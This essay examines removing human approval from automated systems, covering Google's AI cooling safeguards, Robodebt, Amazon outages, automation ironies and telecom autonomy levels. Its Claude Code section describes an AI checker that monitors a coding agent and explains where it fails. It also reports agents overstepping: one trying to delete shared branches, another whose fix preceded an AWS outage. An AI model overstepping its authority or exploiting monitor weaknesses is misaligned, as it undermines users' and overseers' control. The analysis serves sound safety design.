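Google combined several of these controls when it stopped asking people to approve changes to the cooling of its data centres. In 2016, Google and its AI company DeepMind built a system that recommended cooling settings, which operators checked and carried out themselves. According to *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018), the operators prompted the change. They had learned from the AI, for example to spread the cooling load over more equipment, but found that carrying out its recommendations took too much effort and supervision, so they asked whether Google could get similar energy savings without the manual work.

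By 2018 the AI was controlling the cooling directly. Every five minutes, it takes readings from thousands of sensors, predicts how different combinations of settings would affect energy use, and picks the one that should use the least energy within its safety limits. The data centre's own control system checks the choice before carrying it out.

Google built eight safeguards around this cycle. Two of them work before the AI acts. The AI discards any action it isn't confident about, and each remaining action has to pass two sets of limits: a list that the operators wrote, and the separate limits in the local control system. The other six deal with trouble while the AI is running:

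- software continuously monitors for breaches of the safety limits;
- if a breach occurs, control passes automatically to a neutral state;
- the handover is smooth, to avoid sudden changes in the cooling;
- the AI in the cloud stays in constant contact with the equipment;
- conventional rules are ready to run the plant without the AI;
- operators can override the AI or leave AI control at any time.

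The conventional rules matter because a data centre must keep cooling its servers when an operator switches off the AI. The plant then returns to ordinary automated control.

Google also kept the AI within a narrower range of settings than it could have used, accepting smaller savings. Even so, the improvement in cooling efficiency grew from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later. Gamble and Gao attribute this to the growth in training examples from roughly 12 million to more than 80 million. They planned to widen the range as the technology matured, which is a form of gradual rollout.

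The 30% is Google's own figure. It compares the plants with their past performance rather than with similar plants that kept human approval, so other changes may explain part of it. Gamble and Gao also didn't report how often the safeguards were triggered, which would have helped show how much the AI depended on them.

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes later live experiments with the building-equipment company Trane at two facilities outside Google's data centres. A related system saved about 9% and 13% of energy there. The buildings were different, so the smaller savings don't mean the original system got worse.

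Cooling is unusually well suited to this arrangement because the goal and the safe range can be expressed as numbers, and thermometers soon reveal a bad decision. But most of the safeguards depend on the sensors. If a thermometer reads too low, the AI may choose too little cooling, and the software that checks for breaches may not detect the problem. Separate thermometers or an operator who notices a hot room would protect against this better than a third set of software limits.

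### An automatic checker for a coding agent

Nobody can write a safe range for every command a coding agent might run, so Claude Code's auto mode uses another AI model to check shell commands, web requests and changes outside the user's project. Claude can read and search files without this check. It can also edit files inside the project without it, because the user can undo those edits with version control, software that keeps earlier versions.

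The checker works in two stages to keep the cost down. A quick first stage gives a yes or no and leans toward blocking. Only the actions it flags go to a slower second stage, which reasons about them. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two together 0.4%.

Anthropic gives the checker the user's messages and Claude's actions, but withholds Claude's explanations and the contents of the files and web pages Claude has read. Claude's explanations therefore can't lead it to accept a bad action, and instructions hidden in a web page can't reach it. A human reviewer usually does see the agent's explanation and may find it persuasive. The drawback of the restriction is that if Claude tries to cancel a job the user never named, the checker can't determine whether Claude looked up the job number or made it up.

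More than 20 default rules tell the checker what to block:

- destroying data or sending it outside;
- weakening security, for example by switching off logs;
- using things the agent has no reason to trust, such as passwords it happened to find;
- getting around reviews or affecting other people's work, for example by releasing code straight to a live system.

The checker also has to decide whether the user authorised an action. In an example based on an incident at Anthropic, a user asked Claude to "clean up old branches" (old lines of work on the code), and Claude tried to delete branches on the shared server. Auto mode would block this, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

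The checker should never approve certain actions, even with the user's permission. According to Anthropic, a user who wants to send secrets to an outside party, for example, has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Organisations can add their own absolute bans.

When the checker blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and is supposed to find a safer way rather than work around the block. After repeated blocks, the system escalates to the user by returning to manual approval, because the blocks suggest that Claude is trying to do something the user doesn't want. If no user is present, the program ends instead.

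The checker still makes mistakes, and in an early test it missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that Claude had attempted in real sessions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks Claude to tidy a code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the change's history. Anthropic couldn't find wording for the checker's instructions that fixed this without drawbacks that outweighed the benefit.

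Fixing one weakness can also create another. Anthropic strengthened the checker after Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked it. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Anyone who changes a checker needs to run the old tests as well as the new ones.

Anthropic doesn't present the checker as sufficient by itself. At launch, *Auto mode for Claude Code* advised users to keep running auto mode in isolated environments, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure. A programmer who only switches on auto mode relies much more heavily on the checker than one who follows this advice and also has a sandbox, version control and a person reviewing the riskiest actions.

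### Robodebt

Australia's welfare department removed its officers' checks without adding comparable controls. For years it had compared benefit claims with tax records. When the two didn't match, an officer looked into the file, and staff reviewed about 20,000 of the most likely overpayments a year. From 2015 the department automated the process in a scheme that became known as Robodebt. By the end of 2016 it was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ, an Australian legal magazine.

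The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a report on the conduct of six people involved, explains the calculation. The system took a person's annual income from tax records and divided it evenly among the year's fortnights. If the average was higher than the income the person had reported for a fortnight, the system treated the difference as hidden income. It then asked them to prove otherwise, and if they couldn't, the department demanded the money back.

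Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost their job and claimed benefits for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting that they earned nothing. Their income for the year was A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. The system would count A$1,000 as undeclared income in every fortnight on benefits. Such cases were common because many people on benefits have irregular work. The method also broke social security law.

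The letter to the recipient was the main check left. It worked like the level 6 veto on the 1978 scale, because the debt went ahead unless the recipient stopped it. But the scheme went back to the 2010–11 financial year, so recipients might have to find payslips several years old. A welfare officer could have asked an employer for records before anyone received a demand.

The scheme had a pilot, a pause and an outside investigation, but none of them stopped it for good. After public criticism, the department paused the system in January 2017. The system resumed after the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, concluded that April that it was operating lawfully. Such an investigation depends on accurate information, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission found in 2026 that one official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during it. The Commission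 also found that another official had misled those preparing the original proposal for Cabinet.

The government's top legal adviser found in September 2019 that parts of the method didn't comply with the law. *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, reports that the government stopped raising debts solely on averaged income from November 2019, and that in 2020 it settled a class action and reduced to zero all debts that relied on averaging.

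By one count in *Accountability and justice*, a report that called for a Royal Commission, the Robodebt scheme had raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The Australian Greens' *Robodebt* puts the number of people at 453,000 and cites the Royal Commission's finding that the scheme, which was supposed to save A$1.5 billion, cost the government a net A$565 million.

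The Royal Commission called the removal of the human element from Robodebt "a key factor in the harm it did", as quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. An approval step alone would not necessarily have prevented that harm. An officer approving 20,000 notices a week from a screen that showed only averaged income would have had no reason to reject them. Earlier officers protected people by looking for other evidence.

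Other controls could have done the same job. A fixed rule against raising a debt from averaged income alone, which the government eventually adopted, would have prevented the error. A sampled audit would have found it quickly. If only one debt in five was wrong, an auditor who recalculated 50 debts from payslips would have had less than one chance in 10,000 of finding no mistakes. The Royal Commission found the system so rigid that it would run until people changed its rules, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. An automatic halt when too many recipients disproved their debts would have forced somebody to examine the system.

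The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended several safeguards that could take the approver's place. It said people affected by an automated decision should have a clear way to seek a review and a plain explanation of how the system works. Departments should publish their rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them, and a public body should have the power to audit automated decisions. Staff should not collect a debt while someone is disputing it, unless the law expressly allows it. This last rule would let software calculate a debt without approval but delay collection, the most harmful step, if the person disputes the debt.

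### Did Amazon bring approval back?

Amazon is the best-known recent example of a company adding approval after problems with an automated system, but the story is only partly true. In December 2025, a tool for tracking spending on AWS, Amazon's cloud business, failed in one region. The Financial Times reported that engineers had let an AI agent fix a problem without intervention. Amazon blamed user error, saying that somebody had set the access permissions wrongly and that any tool could have caused the same fault.

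Amazon nevertheless introduced "mandatory peer review for production access", meaning a colleague has to check before an engineer gets access to a live system. Before the incident, AWS staff hadn't always had a colleague review the output of its AI coding tool, according to TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap*. The Stack, a technology news site, pointed out that Amazon hadn't specified who counted as a peer or whether the rule applied to access by AI agents. This is therefore a documented case of a company adding human approval, but it isn't clear that the approval covers an AI's decisions.

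Amazon's explanation also suggests a different remedy, which is to narrow the permissions. If the permissions were too broad, narrower ones would have contained the mistake with or without peer review. Peer review is useful for mistakes that narrower permissions would still allow.

The reports from March 2026 are weaker evidence. After several outages on Amazon's shopping site, one lasting about six hours, the Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer to sign off on AI-assisted changes. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) included Amazon's denial that any such rule existed. Amazon later called reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools false and said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code.

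Internal documents did describe some tighter controls. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that a senior vice president wrote that Amazon would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most important parts of its retail site. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reported that the tighter controls affected about 335 systems, and The Indian Express' *Amazon looks to add stricter checks after outages* reported that engineers would need additional approvals. This could be consistent with Amazon's denial if the rule covered every change to those systems, whether a person or a machine wrote it.

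The executive described the measures as temporary and promised more durable safeguards, including automated ones. A company can introduce an approval requirement within a day, which can reduce risk while engineers build something better. But an approver might not have stopped the one incident that Amazon linked to AI. An engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki, and a colleague who consulted the same wiki might have agreed.

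### The people who stay to watch

Most of these arrangements still rely on a person to notice trouble and take over. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) describes several problems with this, including the fading of that person's skills. Another is that designers automate the work they know how to automate, which leaves people the hardest cases. If the telecom software handles the 1,140 clearest repairs each day, the engineers get the 60 unclear ones and the disasters.

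Bainbridge also cited research showing that even a highly motivated person can't stay focused for more than about half an hour on a display where little changes. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then someone has to notice if the alarm stops working.

To take over, a person needs to understand what the system is doing at that moment, as well as have general skill. Bainbridge observed that operators in process plants often came in before their shift to get a feel for the state of the process. An engineer called to a failing network at three in the morning has no such preparation. Researchers call the slow or mistaken response that results from this lack of preparation the out-of-the-loop problem. In an experiment by Endsley and Kiris (1995), people made navigation decisions with the help of software that then failed. Those who had relied on it most took longer to decide after it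 failed and understood the situation less well.

Handing control back to people can be fatal when they have little time to react. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot switched off. The pilots never recovered from the stall that followed, and the aircraft hit the sea less than five minutes later, killing all 228 people on board. Investigators found several causes, but the crew had to work out what was happening just after the autopilot had stopped flying the aircraft.

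Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues measured this trade-off in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014), a meta-analysis of 18 experiments. More automation improved routine performance and reduced workload as long as it worked. When it failed, people who had used more of it performed worse and knew less about what was going on. These losses were most likely once software moved from analysing information to choosing an action.

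That boundary comes before the approval step. A reviewer who receives a finished proposal has already handed over the choice, so the telecom engineers may have lost much of their understanding while they were still approving every repair. Removing approval might therefore reduce awareness less than it seems to, and keeping it might do little to preserve their skills. But the evidence comes mostly from simulations, and Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) didn't find the trade-off in realistic simulations of nuclear plant control rooms.

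Monitoring is also harder when the software makes better decisions than the person checking it, because, as Bainbridge pointed out, that person can't easily tell whether a particular decision is right. Google's AI surprised its operators by learning to use cold winter weather to produce colder water than normal, which saved energy. An operator seeing this for the first time would have had to work out whether it was a clever idea or a fault. Safety limits help because the operator only needs to know whether the water is too cold for the equipment, not why the AI chose that temperature.

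Bainbridge's remedy was for operators to practice doing the work by hand regularly. She thought the most reliable systems might need the most training, because their operators get the least experience on the job. The telecom operator could send 5% of faults, chosen at random, to engineers who diagnose them without seeing the software's answer. At eight minutes each, 60 faults a day would take eight hours and cost $800, compared with $12,000 for reviewing every repair. The company could also compare the engineers' diagnoses with the software's to audit about 1,800 cases a month. If 1% of the software's diagnoses are wrong, the sample would include about 18 mistakes a month.

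## How far have telecom networks removed approval?

Real operators have been automating the same kinds of work as the operator in the running example. Some have stopped requiring approval for particular jobs, such as adjusting radio signals when the weather disturbs them. In most of their other work, people still make or share the decisions.

### Who does what at each level

TM Forum and 3GPP, the body that writes the technical standards for mobile networks, both define an autonomous network's level by who performs five tasks. Awareness (observing), analysis, decision and execution are the steps of any automated decision. The fifth task, intent, means setting the goal, such as how quickly a broken mast should return to service.

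The table follows ETSI's *5G; Management and orchestration; Levels of autonomous network* (2024), the European edition of the 3GPP standard TS 28.100.

| Level | Awareness | Analysis | Decision | Execution | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | People | People | People | People | People |
| 1 | Shared | People | People | Shared | People |
| 2 | Shared | Shared | People | Software | People |
| 3 | Software | Shared | Shared | Software | People |
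| 4 | Software | Software | Software | Software | Shared |
| 5 | Software | Software | Software | Software | Software |

These definitions specify who does the work but not how well. Software that often chose the wrong repair could still meet the 3GPP definition of Level 4.

The table also has no column for approval. At Level 3, people and software share decisions, but the standard lets the arrangement vary by situation. An operator could call itself Level 3 whether a reviewer approves every proposal or software settles the easy cases and engineers handle the hard ones.

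### One repair at three levels

Suppose again that traffic through a mast drops to zero at three in the morning because a radio unit has frozen. The 3GPP standard breaks fault repair into smaller steps, and the approval step disappears between Level 2 and Level 4.

| Step | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect readings and remove duplicate alarms | Software, using engineers' rules | Software | Software |
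| Recognise the fault and locate it | Software, using engineers' rules | Software | Software |
| Find the root cause | Engineer | Software, using engineers' rules | Software |
| Work out possible repairs | Engineer | Software for certain faults | Software |
| Choose a repair | Engineer | Software for certain faults | Software |
| Carry it out | Software | Software | Software |
| Set the rules for all this | Engineer | Engineer | Software in certain scenarios, from an engineer's goal |

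At Level 2, the software sorts through the many alarms that one fault can set off and reports which unit is faulty. An engineer works out that the unit has frozen, considers the options and orders a restart, which the software carries out. The engineer does more than a reviewer would, because the software does not propose a fix.

At Level 3, the software also finds the cause. For certain kinds of fault, it then chooses the repair by following rules that engineers have written, and the repair runs without approval. These faults might include frozen radio units, which the software would restart. For other faults, perhaps failing power supplies, it passes its diagnosis to an engineer, who decides what to do. An operator whose reviewers still approve all 1,200 daily repairs is between levels, because its software analyses faults as at Level 3 but a person makes every decision, as at Level 2.

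At Level 4 of the 3GPP standard, the software chooses the repair without human intervention, so restarts don't need approval. Approval therefore ends for some faults at Level 3 and for the rest at Level 4. In a text hosted by Nokia, TM Forum separates the two levels more sharply, describing Level 3 as machines helping people decide under human oversight and Level 4 as autonomous decision-making.

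Level 4 also changes what engineers settle in advance. At Level 3, an engineer might write a rule telling the software to restart any unit that has carried no traffic for ten minutes and has a healthy power supply. At Level 4, the engineer might only set a goal, such as returning masts to service within 15 minutes, and the software would write the rule. An engineer who approves only a goal doesn't know what the software will do to meet it. If a unit froze every night, for example, the software could meet the 15-minute target by restarting it each time, when the sensible repair would be to replace it.

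ETSI's edition of the standard doesn't grade repairs that require a visit to the mast. Software can't change a battery, a circuit board or a cable, so this work doesn't count against an operator's level. An operator can therefore have a Level 4 repair system and still need many technicians.

Under the standard, a decision that a person has reviewed also overrides the software's at every level if the two conflict. This helps only if the person reviews the decision in time.

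### Level 4 covers selected scenarios

An operator that announces Level 4 is normally referring to one job. As Telecoms Tech News (2026) points out, TM Forum's definition limits Level 4 to "select scenarios", and only Level 5 covers all scenarios. A scenario combines a type of work with a part of the network, such as repairing faults in the radio equipment. An operator could reach Level 4 for mast restarts while its engineers still approve every change to a routing filter.

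Even within fault repair, TM Forum's *IG1501A AN L4 Mobile Network Fault Management Solution Package v1.0.0* covers only faults that lie within a single domain, meaning one part of the network. Many faults affect more than one. If a digger cuts the cable that serves a mast, the mast loses its traffic although its radio units are working. Software that monitors only the radio equipment might misdiagnose this as a radio fault and restart the units, which would not repair the cable.

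Malaysia's Digital Nasional Berhad (DNB) has a system similar to the one in the running example. According to Voice&Data's *Ericsson, DNB advance autonomous 5G network operations in Malaysia* (2026), TM Forum validated its radio fault management at Level 4 in three of five categories: equipment, communications and environmental faults. DNB says these account for 98% of its daily incidents. At that share, about 24 of the telecom operator's 1,200 daily repairs would fall outside the validated categories. The 98% counts all incidents in those categories, whether or not the software repairs them correctly.

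Viettel, a Vietnamese operator, has Level 4 certificates for two functions, according to VietnamPlus' *Viettel ranks among world leaders in network operations automation capabilities* (2026). One adjusts radio coverage and can retune the network for a major event in about two minutes. The other reduces power at base stations when few people are using them and restores capacity if quality falls. In both cases, the software can measure the result quickly and reverse a bad adjustment, so a reviewer would add little.

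### NBN Co's system

NBN Co runs Australia's national broadband network. Its fixed wireless service, which uses radio instead of cable, covers 800,000 homes and businesses, many of them in the countryside. In certain weather, the atmosphere bends radio signals, an effect called atmospheric ducting, and connections slow down. Ericsson (2026), which supplied the technology, announced in June 2026 that TM Forum had validated NBN Co's system for managing ducting at Level 4, the first such validation in Australia.

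A person sets the objective for the service. An AI agent then turns it into tasks, monitors performance, predicts when connections will get worse and traces the cause. It generates and carries out a fix, which it can roll back automatically. According to Telecoms Tech News, the system got the top mark in all eight areas of capability assessed, for a score of 4.0.

This task is well suited to running without approval. Ducting comes and goes with the weather, so a fix that waits in a queue may arrive after the problem has passed. The software can soon detect whether speeds have recovered, and the changes can be undone. The possible harm is also limited because the connections are already slow when the software acts, although a bad fix could make them slower.

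The validation covers one service in one part of NBN Co's network, and the claim that the system works without human intervention applies only to its "standard operational flow". Anything unusual can still go to a person. Telecoms Tech News suggests asking of any Level 4 announcement what counts as non-standard, how often it happens and who is on duty when it does. If one ducting event in 1,000 goes to an engineer, NBN Co has practically removed people from the job, but if one in five does, it has removed them only from the easy cases and still needs a team that understands the hard ones.

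### How many operators have got there

By June 2026, TM Forum had awarded 40 Level 4 validations to 17 operators. By November the total was 53 at 20 operators, up from 15 at six operators a year earlier, according to TelecomTV's *Asia leads the way towards the autonomous, AI-native telco* (2026). Asia accounted for 87% of the validations.

The growth is fast, but 53 validations among 20 operators is an average of fewer than three each, and a national network involves far more than three jobs. Ratings of whole networks have risen much less. In a TM Forum survey reported by Telecoms Tech News, 21% of operators rated themselves at Level 3 or above overall, up from 19% a year before, and that increase could easily reflect a difference in who answered. Most operators are between Levels 2 and 3, so people still make or share most decisions about repairs and settings.

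| Measure | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Level 4 validations | 15, late 2025 | 53, November 2026 |
| Operators with at least one | 6, late 2025 | 20, November 2026 |
| Surveyed operators at Level 3 or above overall | 19% | 21% |

Certificate counts can also overstate the number of Level 4 systems, because TM Forum assesses systems below that level too. Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks* (2026) reports that TM Forum presented 37 certificates in November 2025 for progress toward Level 4. That is more than twice the number of Level 4 certificates in TelecomTV's account of the same period, so the 37 probably include some for systems that scored below Level 4.

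Operators have also done much of the scoring themselves, and they have an obvious reason to be generous. Bain's *Is your telco winning the race to autonomous networks* analysed 45 sets of self-assessed results from TM Forum's evaluation tool. TM Forum does check the assessments it validates, and an independent panel examined operating data from Viettel.

A newer approach tests the live network. CAICT, a Chinese research institute, used records from China Unicom's working network to assess how it manages faults in its core, the central part that carries everyone's traffic. PR Newswire's *China Unicom Completes the World's First Standardized Live-Network Assessment of Autonomous Networks* (2026), a press release, reports a score of 3.8 and successful diagnoses in 98.3% of cases. The diagnosis rate is more informative than a level alone because it gives some indication of how often the software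 is right. But the release doesn't explain how the assessors decided a diagnosis was successful, or what happened in the other 1.7% of cases. At the telecom operator, 1.7% would be about 20 repairs a day, and a wrong repair in the core can do far more damage than one at a mast.

The research firm TeckNexus tracks 50 operators and found none that had removed human review of exceptions, according to Telecoms Tech News, which argues that this is consistent with Level 4. Operators have narrowed approval to the cases that the software passes to people, so the amount of work left for reviewers depends on how many such cases there are.

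Operators plan to go much further. In June, TM Forum reported that 81% of operators aimed to reach Level 4 or above by 2030. Viettel wants its entire network, including the core, at Level 4 by then, with Level 5 in suitable areas, although no standard yet exists for assessing Level 5. Most of the examples so far have been adjustments that engineers can easily undo, but automating the core would let software make changes that could disconnect a whole country.

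### Checking a change when no person does

Software can test a change to a network's settings on a simulated copy, called a digital twin, before making it on the live network. Viettel plans to build such twins. The software would load the network's current settings into the copy, make the change there and check whether traffic still reached its destination without overloading any equipment. Only a change that passed would go to the live network.

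A simulation is reliable only if its copy of the network is accurate. Xona Partners, the consultants who examined the Rogers outage, consider it hard to reproduce a working network in a laboratory and to simulate a large enough range of faults. For example, if the copy holds 10,000 routes and the real network holds a million, a change that floods a router with every route might pass in the copy and crash the real router. Simulation is also better suited to planned changes than to repairs. To test restarting a frozen radio unit, the software would have to reproduce the fault in the copy, and if it has misdiagnosed the fault, it will reproduce the wrong one.

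Another check is automatic rollback. An engineer applies a change to a router and sets a time limit, such as ten minutes. If the engineer doesn't confirm the change by then, the router returns to its earlier settings. This is especially useful when a mistake cuts off the engineer's own access, because the router needs no further instructions to recover.

If nobody responds, a change that has already run is therefore reversed, whereas at an approval step it would not run at all. An autonomous system can also confirm the change, for example after checking that calls still connect, but the protection then depends on that check. If the change slowly fills a router's memory and the software confirms it after two minutes of normal service, the timer stops long before the router fails and will not reverse the change.

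Since no single check suits every change, Ericsson researchers proposed in 2026 that the check should match how critical the action is. At the telecom operator, a restart might need only a quick test of the power supply, new settings for 300 masts might have to pass a simulation, and a change to a routing filter might need a simulation, a timer and an engineer's approval. But a person or program has to rate each action, and an action rated too low gets too weak a check.

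A competing proposal, drafted at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, puts human authority first. The draft is not binding, but others in the industry share the concern behind it. In August 2026 the Next Generation Mobile Networks Alliance, an operator-led group, said that the industry needed to agree on trustworthiness, explainability, governance and human oversight before it could use AI agents widely. Pearce (2026), in *Autonomous networks are one thing*, reported that the newest AI models were exposing new security risks just as operators were pushing to run their networks with agents.

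Much of this disagreement is about what authority requires. If a person has to approve every action, the operator again faces 50 proposals an hour and a queue. If people only need to set the goals and limits and be able to overrule the software, Level 4 already allows for that. The hard cases are changes that take effect too fast for anyone to overrule and that nobody can easily reverse. People have little authority over these unless they exercise it beforehand, and the operator needs a reliable way to recognise such changes.

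### How Rogers lowered its guard

Rogers's system for recognising risky changes failed in 2022. The company was upgrading its core network, which carried its mobile, home phone and internet traffic, in seven phases. Its risk algorithm, which took past success into account, rated the first change High and later ones Medium. After five phases went smoothly, it rated the sixth Low.

Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024) explains that a Low rating excused staff from additional scrutiny, higher levels of approval and laboratory testing. This went against industry practice, which calls for all three when a change affects how routes spread through a core network.

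Unlike the first five phases, the sixth removed a safeguard. Staff tidying up old settings deleted a filter from the distribution routers, which sit between customers' connections and the network's core. Without it, the distribution routers sent the core routers more routes than they could process, which crashed them.

| Time, 8 July 2022 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 4:43 am | Staff remove the filter |
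| Within two minutes | The core begins to fail |
| 6:00 am | Rogers' technology chief warns two rivals of the outage and of possible cyberattacks |
| About 6:50 am | Staff reach the network operations centre |
| 8:39 am | Rogers notifies the networks that handle emergency calls |
| 8:54 am | Rogers first tells its customers, on Twitter |
| Early evening | Engineers identify the cause, about 14 hours after the outage began |
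| 7:00 am the next day | The outage ends after a gradual restoration |

More than 12 million customers lost service, and many of them couldn't reach emergency services. The failure also disrupted Interac, a payment system used across Canada.

The recovery was slow partly because engineers normally reached the routers through the core and now had to travel to them. Staff used Rogers phones, which no longer worked, so they needed SIM cards from other operators, sent out by the company, to talk to each other. At first, they also had no error logs from the crashed routers.

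Rogers had made several changes that night, so it was harder to tell which one to reverse. Technicians first focused on the core routers, which had crashed, rather than the distribution routers that were flooding them. An autonomous network could make the cause even harder to find. At the telecom operator, an engineer investigating a fault that began within the past hour would have about 50 recent repairs to consider. Repair software that reached the routers through the same core would also have lost contact with them.

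Rogers hadn't limited the number of routes each core router would accept, and Xona Partners conclude that such a limit could have prevented the outage. Rogers also hadn't set its routers to undo changes that staff didn't confirm, though the consultants think it unclear whether this would have helped. Undoing the change on the distribution routers might have restored the filter and stopped the flood of routes, but the core would already have crashed, and staff might have confirmed the change before they noticed any trouble.

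A laboratory test with as many routes as the real network would probably have been more useful than another approval, because the laboratory's core routers would have crashed too. A senior manager asked to approve the removal of an old filter might easily have agreed. The company already audited changes, and the audit didn't flag this one.

People planned the upgrade and deleted the filter, but Rogers had automated the choice of how much scrutiny the change received. Its algorithm dropped the requirements for senior approval and testing of filter changes because earlier phases had succeeded, so nobody had to decide to drop them. A system that matches checks to criticality could fail in the same way if it lowers an action's rating whenever similar actions go well.

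Rogers has since written a new algorithm that considers more factors and would have rated the sixth phase High. That change would now be a restricted type, which requires a stricter audit and approval from senior technical staff. Xona Partners consider the algorithm an improvement but caution that it is complex and that its effectiveness will become clear only with use. An operator could add a simpler protection with a fixed rule that past successes never lower the rating of a change to a routing filter.
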